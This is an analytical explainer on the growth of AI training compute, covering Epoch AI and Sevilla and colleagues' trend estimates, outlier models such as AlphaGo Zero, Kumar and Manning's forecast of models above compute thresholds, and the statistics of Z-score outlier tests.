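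Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or the large-scale models had split off from the rest. They favoured the split because it fitted the years after 2017 better and because companies had started to spend far more on individual models. If they were right, OpenAI's line began among ordinary models and ended among large-scale ones, so its slope included the jump from one group to the other. Lyzhov compared only the largest runs, after the jump, and saw little growth.

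Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of period alone is enough to explain the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months. So a reader can accept their growth rate for ordinary models without accepting that large-scale models follow a separate trend.

The near-stall that Lyzhov found was temporary. Training compute rose by a factor of about 68 from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling every five and a half months.

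### The 2024 update and present rates

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models released since 2010. It dropped the separate large-scale trend and replaced the Z-score cutoff with the simpler top-ten definition of a frontier model. The old cutoff would have given growth of 3.7 times a year for the largest models since 2010, compared with 5.3 times under the new definition.

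The estimated growth rate hardly depends on the size of the top group. Epoch AI tried every size from 5 to 20 models and got rates between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis of what drove the growth also found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. The later change from a top ten to a top five is therefore unlikely to have changed the published rate much.

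The first five rows below come from the 2024 update. The last two are current figures from Our World in Data and from Epoch AI's dashboard.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top ten | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
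| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |
| Notable | 2010 to December 2026 | 4.3 times | not given | 5.7 months |
| Top five language models | 2020 to November 2026 | 5 times | 4 to 6 | 5.2 months |

Training compute for language models grew at the 9.5-fold rate because early language models used much less compute than the largest models in other fields. They caught up around 2020, near the release of GPT-3, and compute for the largest language models then grew at about the same rate as the frontier as a whole. Extrapolating the 9.5-fold rate would therefore have overestimated later growth, as extrapolating the 2018 trend did.

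Growth rates fitted to short periods are very uncertain. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That range is compatible with both a severe slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

Epoch AI's published figures don't always agree. For a regression on 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4 times a year in the headline and 4.7 times in the results table, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The difference is too small to change whether a model counts as an outlier, but over ten years the higher rate gives a projection nearly twice as large.

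The highest known compute figure has recently grown more slowly than the frontier trend. GPT-6 Astra used about 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, it would have used about 6.5 times as much. This could be the start of another pause like the one after AlphaGo Zero, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

### How the AlphaGo models change the slope

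AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program from 2017, steepened OpenAI's trend because they came at the end of the period it covered. They flatten a line fitted to data starting in 2016 because they come near the beginning.

The effect is largest when researchers fit only record-setting models. Sevilla and colleagues did this for 2016 to 2022, with and without the two AlphaGo models.

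| | Record-setting models | R-squared | Doubling time | Slope, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo models | 7 | 0.66 | 8.5 months | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Without them | 9 | 0.93 | 7.5 months | 0.3 to 0.6 |

Removing two models increases the number of records from seven to nine. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute than several later models, which become record-setters once it is removed.

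The paper gives two doubling times for the fit that includes the AlphaGo models, one year in the text and 8.5 months in the table. The table is probably right, since it also shows the fitted line rising from 4 × 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in about six years, or a doubling every nine months. By the table's figures, including these outliers lengthens the doubling time by only one month and mainly makes the estimate less certain. Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on record-setting models in general, because outliers are likely to dominate them.

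The two AlphaGo models have less effect on the trend in Epoch AI's top-ten group. Growth over the whole period from 2010 to 2024 is 5.3 times a year with or without them. When Epoch AI allowed the line to bend, it found a slowdown around January 2018 in both cases, but the rate after the bend was 3.3 times a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.2 times without them. Including them also made the slowdown look more certain. Epoch AI compared the bent and straight lines with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. The bent line scored better by 38 points with the AlphaGo models and by 21 without them.

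Epoch AI left the two models out of its preferred estimate because they used most of their compute to simulate games that generated training data, unlike most modern models. Excluding outliers also makes statistical sense, because an outlier pulls the fitted line towards itself and so looks less unusual than it is. But removing every inconvenient model would produce a tidy trend from any data, so it is good practice to publish fits with and without the outliers, as Epoch AI and Sevilla and colleagues did.

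The data behind the 428-model regression list AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than the earlier estimates and a tenth of what GNMT, a Google translation model, used a year before. Epoch AI's field guide allows staff to calculate compute from the updates to a model's parameters, so the lower figure may leave out the compute used for the simulated games. With that figure, compute grew by a factor of about 1,400 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero instead of 300,000, and the doubling time becomes 5.8 months, close to the long-run rate for all notable models. Leaving out the simulated games could therefore remove most of the difference between the 2018 trend and the later ones.

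### Choosing the trend for a comparison

The trend of all notable models shows how much compute a notable model typically used at a given date, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether one model is unusual. The trend of the largest models shows how fast the upper limit is rising, which matters more for forecasting the next record or when models will cross a compute threshold.

A model can look very different depending on which trend it is compared with. DeepMind's language model Gopher, from December 2021, took 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 30 times the level that Sevilla and colleagues' regular-scale line had reached by early 2022, but almost exactly the level of their large-scale line. A model in the top five by training compute will nearly always lie above the trend for all notable models, so being above it is not evidence that anything unusual happened.

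Mixing the two trends exaggerates growth. In a summary of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Doubling every six months for twelve years gives a factor of only about 17 million. Getting close to 10 billion requires comparing a small model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021 or 2022.

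## Describing how models are spread around the trend

A trend line shows how much compute was usual at a given date, but not how far models typically are from it. A model trained with ten times the usual compute is remarkable if most models lie within a factor of two of the line, but not if most lie within a factor of twenty. Notable models are closer to the second case.

### Measures of spread

Epoch AI's June 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a convenient small example. It includes compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models, which are enough to calculate the usual measures of spread.

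| Measure | Value for the 25 models |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP (logarithm 25.4) |
| Mean | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Middle half of the models | 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Range | 1.0 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (1.7 orders of magnitude) |
| Standard deviation of log compute | 0.39 orders of magnitude |
| Models within one order of magnitude of the largest | 6 of 25 |
| Those six models' share of the compute | 67% |
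| Largest model's share of the compute | 37% |

The mean is twice the median because of one model, xAI's Grok-3. Of the 25 models, 19 used less compute than the mean. Without Grok-3, the mean would drop to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the median would hardly change. Medians and averages of log compute therefore describe a typical model better than the mean does.

The range depends only on the largest and smallest models and tends to widen as a data set grows. All 25 models lie within two orders of magnitude of Grok-3, but only because the list leaves out everything below 10^25 FLOP. The same cutoff makes the standard deviation far smaller than for notable models in general.

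Over a longer period, growth adds to the spread. The trend rises by a factor of 4.3 a year, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. Even if every model lay exactly on the trend line, training compute would have a standard deviation of 0.18 orders of magnitude across a year of evenly spaced releases, and 1.1 across six years. Measuring the spread of the residuals removes this effect.

Sevilla and colleagues did not publish a residual spread, but their results allow a rough calculation:

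residual standard deviation = b × s × √((1 − R²) / R²)

Here b is the slope of the line and s is the standard deviation of the release dates. For 79 models from 2016 to early 2022, the slope was about 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and R-squared was 0.33. If the releases were evenly spaced, s would be 1.7 years and the residual standard deviation would be about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

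If the residuals also followed a bell curve, more than a fifth of models would use at least ten times as much compute as the trend line indicates, and about 7% would use at least a hundred times as much.

The same calculation gives 1.1 orders of magnitude for the regular-scale models alone and 0.4 for the large-scale ones. The large-scale figure is low partly because the researchers selected those models for being near the top. They also removed a few models with very low compute, so the full spread is somewhat wider.

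Estimation errors make the spread look larger than it is, though usually not by much. The factor-of-3 interval for a "confident" estimate corresponds to an error of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would make a true spread of 1.3 look like 1.33. If every estimate were "speculative", it would look like 1.6.

### Most models are small, but most compute goes to a few

Counting models and adding up their compute give opposite pictures of the same year. The most detailed evidence comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). This study, from the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, aimed to forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in laws and policies.

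Kumar and Manning used 296 notable models released from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because many of that year's smaller models seemed to be missing from the database, and they removed the AlphaGo family as outliers. For each year they worked out what share of the total training compute went to models up to each size. On logarithmic axes, the result was close to a straight line every year:

A(m) = m^k

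In this formula, m is a model's training compute as a fraction of that year's largest, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that went to models at or below that fraction. The exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models trained with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute account for 10% of the total, and models within one order of magnitude of the largest account for the other 90%.

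The table shows the pattern for 2023. The largest model that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column divides the compute in each band by the size at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, as Kumar and Manning do in a worked example.

| Orders of magnitude below the largest | Training compute per model (FLOP) | Share of all compute | Implied number of models |
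|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 90% | 8 |
| 1 to 2 | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 8.6% | 7 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1% | 9 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 0.01% | 10 |

About 8 of these 43 models used 90% of the compute. A lower band would need ten times as many models as the band above to match its compute, but it has far fewer than that.

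The implied numbers are only approximate. Kumar and Manning counted 4 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2023, 7 between 10^24 and 10^25, and 14 between 10^23 and 10^24. The four largest were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for them add up to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about three-quarters of the year's total.

Missing small models have fairly little effect on shares of compute, but the median and the share of models near the top depend heavily on which small models Epoch AI includes. For example, adding a thousand models of 10^21 FLOP each to the 2023 data would raise total compute by less than 1% but lower the median to 10^21 FLOP.

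The largest model's share of each year's training compute varies widely. It was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020, 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022, 37% for Gemini Ultra in 2023 and about 10% for GPT-4o in 2024. In 2018 an image classifier, ResNet-101, accounted for 78%, which Kumar and Manning set aside as an outlier.

They also counted the models released each year that were close to the largest model up to that time.

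| Distance from the largest model to date | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Within 1 | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Within 1.5 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 17 |

These counts did not rise steadily after 2021. Over the same four years, the cumulative number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54. More models exceed a fixed threshold every year because the whole distribution is moving up.

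### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

To forecast future counts, Kumar and Manning assumed that compute would keep dividing across model sizes in the same way. The forecast has five steps:

1. Project the world's total compute for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3 times a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, had total AI compute growing 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight, for a median of 4.1.
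2. Reserve part of it for training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Choose the size of the largest run, which takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute across the size bands, with k between 0.9 and 1.1.
5. Draw random models in each band until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

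| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

By contrast, the median number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest stays at 14 to 16 a year.

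The third step strongly affects the results. In Kumar and Manning's worked example, each size band contains about 56 models if the largest run takes 5% of the compute, but only 5 if it takes 50%. When the largest run is smaller, the models in every band are smaller too, so the same compute can train more of them.

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90% interval. They had chosen the input ranges using data from the same years, so this supports the method less than a test on new data would. Some intervals were also very wide. For the number of models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54.

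The 2028 interval of 103 to 306 also leaves out some important uncertainty. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with k between 0.5 and 0.7 to allow for small models missing from the database. The median for 10^25 FLOP rose to 359, above the top of the original interval. The median was 221 when they assumed that 70 to 90% of compute goes to training, instead of 30 to 40%. They think their main medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

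### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's June 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP breaks down as follows.

| Country | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, xAI 2, Meta 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 |
| China | 4 | Zhipu 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 |
| France | 2 | Mistral 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco 1 |

One of the 33, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. It counted each base model once, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-405B do not add to the total.

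Of the models on the list, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI's plausible range for Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so its training may have used less than 10^26. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed 10^26 by a wide margin. No estimate had reached 10^27 by December 2026, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's interval of 0 to 5 such models by the end of the year.

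The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is harder to determine. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. He also said that most of the year's Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. A count that assumed every leading model was above 10^26 FLOP would be too high.

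### Concentration by company and country

The United States had 18 (72%) of the 25 models with compute estimates on Epoch AI's list, and 90% of their combined compute. xAI's two models accounted for 39% of the compute, with almost all of that share from Grok-3. These shares could change considerably if one large estimate is wrong, and they exclude the eight models without estimates, all from OpenAI or Google.

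Counts of notable models show less concentration. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data, attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. A model whose authors work in several countries counts once for each country. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities alone produced one.

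American models also tend to use more compute than Chinese ones, although Stanford HAI says it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers have not reported their figures. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of notable models and finds that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026. When a model has developers in several countries, its compute is divided equally among those countries to avoid double counting.

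Smaller models come from many more places. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists 20 countries and territories with at least one model above 10^23 FLOP, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine. According to Epoch AI, American developers had made over half of the models above that level by September 2025, and Chinese developers had made a quarter. The European Union had 45 such models and the United Kingdom had 41.

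A country's or company's share of training compute differs from its share of all AI compute, much of which goes to running models for users. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although they train nearly all of the largest models.

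### Differences between fields

The same amount of training compute can be ordinary for a language model and extreme for a vision model. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trend lines for different fields, covering 2009 to early 2022.

| Field | Systems | Trend line, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^21 | 6.0 (5.1 to 7.4) |
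| Language | 36 | 1 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^23 | 4.8 (4.1 to 6.2) |
| Games | 13 | 4 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^23 | 4.5 (−4.1 to 35.5) |
| Other | 19 | 1 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^21 | 6.8 (5.8 to 8.2) |

Training compute grew steadily in both vision and language, but by 2022 the trend line for language was about 30 times higher than the one for vision. A vision model trained with 10^23 FLOP that year would have been 17 times above the vision trend but below the language trend.

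For games, the interval for the doubling time includes negative values, which would mean that compute was shrinking. Doubling times become extremely large as growth approaches zero, so the slope is a better guide. Its interval runs from about zero to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or from about no growth to more than tenfold growth each year.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest three explanations: too little data, games so different from one another that each is its own field, or less systematic effort to push the field forward. The game models also include both very large company projects, such as AlphaGo Zero, and modest ones. Some of the low-compute models the researchers removed were also game programs, for poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Comparing a new game program with "the trend in games" therefore means very little.

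Robotics had fewer than ten systems in the 2022 data, so Sevilla and colleagues put it in "other" with speech, driving, recommender systems and several more. That group's steady growth is not evidence that robotics grew steadily. They did not give biology its own line either, although one protein model, ProtT5-XXL, was large enough to be a borderline case for the large-scale group.

By mid-2025, language models had moved further ahead in training compute. Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none in biology, audio, games or image generation. Stable Diffusion 3, a leading image generator, used less than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI did include three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, but it had no direct compute figures for them and inferred their scale from the quality of their videos and their developers' resources.

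### The shape of the distribution

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of whether log compute among notable models follows a bell curve, leans to one side or has two humps. After looking at a scatter plot and smoothed histograms of each year's models, Kumar and Manning decided against fitting a standard distribution because it was unclear which one, if any, would fit.

There is some reason to expect the logarithm of training compute to follow a bell curve around the trend. Training compute is the product of several factors, such as the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so its logarithm is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. But there are only a few factors here, and they are not independent, since a company that can afford more chips can usually afford to run them for longer.

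Kumar and Manning's formula implies a flatter distribution. With k equal to 1, each order of magnitude below the largest model contains the same number of models, and the implied numbers for 2023 are roughly equal. However, they fitted cumulative shares, which look smooth even when the underlying data are uneven. The actual counts of 4, 7 and 14 rise towards smaller sizes, and the database probably misses more models at those sizes.

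Those missing models also make skew hard to judge, because a histogram of notable models could easily be skewed even if the distribution of all trained models is not.

Sevilla and colleagues separated large-scale models from the rest with a cutoff, which would split even a single bell curve in two. Two humps would fit the idea that these models form a separate group, but a real difference between groups doesn't always produce a second hump. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude, the centres would have to differ by a factor of about 160, far more than the factor of 30 between language and vision models in 2022.

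Percentiles of the residuals describe the spread without assumptions about the shape of their distribution. "Higher above the line than 95% of notable models released within a year of it" means the same thing whether the distribution is a bell curve or has two humps, but "two standard deviations above the line" corresponds to a known percentage only if the shape is known.

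## Testing whether a model is an outlier

To call a model an outlier, a researcher has to decide which models to compare it with, how to measure its distance from them, and how large that distance must be. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues made all three decisions with a single score, which they used to separate large-scale models from the rest.

### The Z-score rule

The score compares a model's log compute with that of its neighbours in time:

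Z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the model's training compute, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of that logarithm across all models released within a set time before or after the model.

Sevilla and colleagues first removed models with Z below −2, which had used unusually little compute for their time. The paper's text gives their number as 5 out of 123, but one of its charts marks seven. Among models from 2016 onwards, they called those with Z of 0.76 or more large-scale and the others regular-scale. They kept the large-scale models in the data because they wanted to study cutting-edge models.

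The upper cutoff is much looser than the lower one. If log compute followed a bell curve, about 2% of models would score below −2, but 22% would score above 0.76. A "large-scale" model in this sense only has to be in roughly the top quarter for its time, which is a much weaker standard than most people have in mind for an outlier. Epoch AI now uses the same term for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever its date.

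### Eight models from 2016 to 2018

The table below applies the rule to eight models released within two years of one another, so each is a neighbour of all the others. Seven of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Training cluster size*. For AlphaGo Zero, the table uses an older estimate that counts the simulated games, about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3's compute divided by 1.5). The last column repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's lower figure of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

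| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm | Z | Z with the lower AlphaGo Zero figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (translation) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 21.82 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Xception (images) | October 2016 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 20.64 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| MoE-Multi (translation) | January 2017 | 9.4 × 10^19 | 19.97 | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 18.87 | −1.31 | −1.49 |
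| Libratus (poker) | August 2017 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 20.74 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | October 2017 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 23.32 | 1.68 | 0.28 |
| ResNeXt-101 (images) | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 21.94 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1 (language) | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19.26 | −1.05 | −1.14 |

With the older figure, the average logarithm is 20.82 and the standard deviation is 1.49. For AlphaGo Zero, this gives:

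Z = (23.32 − 20.82) / 1.49 = 1.68

The cutoff of 0.76 falls at about 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP, or 14 times the average. Only AlphaGo Zero is above it. ResNeXt-101 falls 3% short of it, which is far less than the likely error in its compute estimate. Its score would be 0.59 if its true compute were half the listed figure, and 0.91 if it were double. The label can also depend on the convention used to calculate the standard deviation, since dividing by eight instead of seven raises ResNeXt-101's score to 0.80.

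ResNeXt-101 is not classified as large-scale, even though it used 18 times as much compute as any other notable model of 2018 in Epoch AI's list. It falls short of the threshold because AlphaGo Zero raises both the average and the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. With the lower compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, ResNeXt-101 and GNMT both count as large-scale, and AlphaGo Zero does not.

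Very small models distort the scores too, so the rule removes them first. Pointer Sentinel-LSTM, a September 2016 language model from Salesforce, took 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP to train. Adding it to the group lowers AlphaGo Zero's score from 1.68 to 1.41. Its own score is −2.04, just low enough for the rule to remove it.

### How much the cutoff matters

Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye and set the cutoff afterwards. The rule makes their judgement repeatable, but because it was derived from that judgement, it is not independent evidence that those models are special.

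The test is hard to repeat exactly, however. The paper's text gives the window as 1.5 years from a model's release, but its table of definitions gives two years. Epoch AI's 2024 update also describes the old rule as using two years. In the group of eight, narrowing the window to 1.5 years lowers GNMT's score from 0.67 to 0.60 and ResNeXt-101's from 0.75 to 0.74, which changes neither model's label. The number of large-scale models also varies between the paper's tables, from 16 to 20.

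Sevilla and colleagues tried two lower cutoffs on the 83 models from 2016 to early 2022. The third column shows the share of models that would fall above each cutoff if they followed a single bell curve.

| Cutoff | Large-scale models | Share expected from a bell curve | Doubling time of large-scale models (95% interval) | Doubling time of regular-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 (24%) | 22% | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 months |
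| 0.60 | 26 (31%) | 27% | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 (39%) | 29% | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 months |

The doubling times barely change, so the slower growth of the large-scale group does not depend on the exact cutoff. But the number of models in the group increases by more than half.

At the original cutoff, the count is 20 models, close to the between 18 and 19 that a bell curve would give if there were no separate class. The lower cutoffs are more informative, because 12 models score between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as a bell curve would put there. If large-scale models formed a clearly separate group, few models should score near the boundary, but many do. Sevilla and colleagues listed 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E.

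### One class of models or two

The main argument for a separate class was that, from 2016 onwards, companies spent far more on some models than earlier trends would have predicted. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They suggest that publicity may have justified some of the spending on game programs and that sales might pay for GPT-3. They acknowledge that, without inside knowledge, it is hard to tell whether these projects were different in kind or just continued a trend.

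They found further support in the models left after removing the large-scale ones. The trend line for 2010 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which is where the regular-scale line for 2016 to 2022 begins. A line through all models from the later period begins about three times higher, at 10^19. On this view, ordinary models continued the earlier trend while a new group appeared that used more compute.

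This evidence is weaker than it looks. The doubling time was 5.3 months before 2016. Afterwards it was 5.9 months for regular-scale models and 6.7 months for all models, and each of these figures lies within the 95% intervals of the other two. A threefold jump is also small when individual models typically lie a factor of 20 from the line and the earlier line is fitted to only 20 models. Removing roughly the top quarter of models at each date from a single population would also leave a steady trend.

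How surprising AlphaGo Zero looks depends on whether one has already assumed it is an outlier. The trend line through all models from 2016 to 2022 gives about 10^20 FLOP for October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used roughly 2,000 times that, or 3.3 orders of magnitude more. The standard deviation estimated earlier for the same 79 models is 1.3 orders of magnitude, which puts AlphaGo Zero about 2.5 standard deviations above the line. The largest of 79 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so by this measure AlphaGo Zero is about where the largest model would be expected.

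The result is different when the regular-scale line is used. AlphaGo Zero was about 5,500 times above that line, or 3.4 standard deviations with the narrower regular-scale spread of 1.1. The chance that at least one of 60 such models would be that far above the line is about 2%. But the narrower spread was calculated without the large-scale models, so it makes any large model look extreme. The wider spread makes large models look less extreme than they are, because it was calculated with AlphaGo Zero and the other models in question included.

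Very large runs also existed before 2015. Epoch AI estimates that training SB-LM, a 2007 language model, took 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about three times as much as AlexNet took five years later. Of the models with compute estimates from within two years of SB-LM, only KN-LM, which came out on the same day, used even a thousandth as much. SB-LM would score 1.05 and KN-LM 0.97, so both would have counted as large-scale if the rule had applied to 2007. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a project could use far more compute than its contemporaries without starting a new era.

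There is therefore good evidence that a few projects were exceptional, but only weak evidence that they formed a class with its own growth rate. Epoch AI's later top-ten definition doesn't depend on whether such a class exists, because there are always ten models in the top ten, even when they differ little from the eleventh. Epoch AI found this definition less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute.

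### Faults in the score

The Z-score also has problems that a better cutoff would not fix. The most obvious is that it counts growth over time as scatter between models. A window of two years on either side of a release covers four years, in which the trend rises by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Evenly spaced releases exactly on the trend line would therefore have a standard deviation of 2.5 / √12, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

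This growth adds to the ordinary spread around the line. Because variances add, a spread of 1.3 becomes √(1.3² + 0.7²), or about 1.5. A model in the middle of its window then needs 14 times the trend, instead of ten times, to reach the cutoff of 0.76. The distortion is worse when a group's members lie close together. With a spread of only 0.4, as among the large-scale models, a model ten times above the line should score 2.5, but growth inside the window reduces its score to 1.2.

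The newest models have the opposite problem, because all their neighbours are older. With a two-year window, the neighbours are one year older on average, so their average compute is lower by a factor of about 4.3. A new model on the trend line would therefore score about 0.5 instead of zero, and a new model with only 2.5 times the trend-line compute would count as large-scale. If the residuals follow a bell curve, 38% of the newest models would pass the cutoff, compared with 19% of models in the middle of the data.

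This affects the original study because its data stop in early 2022. The language models Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG came out in late 2021, so the study had almost no later models to compare them with. A model's score can also fall after publication, even if its compute estimate doesn't change, as newer and larger models enter its window.

Finally, a model that counts towards its own average cannot score above a fixed limit:

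largest possible Z = (n − 1) / √n

Here n is the number of models in the window, including the one under test. To see why, suppose that all the other models have the same log compute and one lies a distance d above them. That model raises the average by d/n, so it lies (n − 1)d/n above the average. The standard deviation is d/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of (n − 1)/√n, which doesn't depend on d.

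| Models in the window | Largest possible Z |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 6.93 |

In the group of eight, multiplying AlphaGo Zero's compute by a million would raise its score only from 1.68 to 2.34. The limit also applies to low scores, so a model can score below −2 only if its window contains at least six models. The 2022 data have 19 models for the 58 years before 2010, or between one and two per four-year window on average, so the rule could hardly ever have removed a low outlier from that period, however extreme it was.

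### Other tests

A model's residual, its distance from a fitted trend line, is the better general measure. It removes the growth that inflates the Z-score, and it isn't biased when a model has neighbours on only one side. The researcher should fit the line without the model being tested, then compare that model's residual with the spread of the others. Near the end of the data, the result still depends on how well the slope is known.

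If a model has enough neighbours but they show no reliable trend, leaving the model out of the average it is compared with removes the upper limit on its score. Calculating the average and standard deviation from only the other seven models raises AlphaGo Zero's score from 1.68 to 2.42. ResNeXt-101's score rises from 0.75 to 0.83, which is enough to classify it as large-scale. Other models can still mask an outlier, though, and AlphaGo Zero is still among ResNeXt-101's neighbours.

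Medians help with masking because one extreme neighbour hardly moves them. A common version of the score is:

median-based score = (x − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the neighbours from their own median. The factor of 1.48 makes the result comparable to an ordinary Z-score when the data follow a bell curve. AlphaGo Zero scores 1.54 here, lower than the 2.42 above, because its seven neighbours are widely scattered. With a million times more compute, it would score 5.0. The method is more useful with dozens of neighbours than with seven, because in such a small group a change to one model near the middle can shift the median substantially.

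Dividing the residual by the slope of the trend gives how many years a model is ahead of the trend. At the current growth rate for notable models, a model with ten times the usual compute is 1.6 years ahead, but at the rate before 2010 it would have been nearly six years ahead. AlphaGo Zero was more than five years ahead of the trend for all models. The measure is easy to explain and useful for forecasting, but it becomes meaningless when growth stalls, because a small residual can then correspond to decades.

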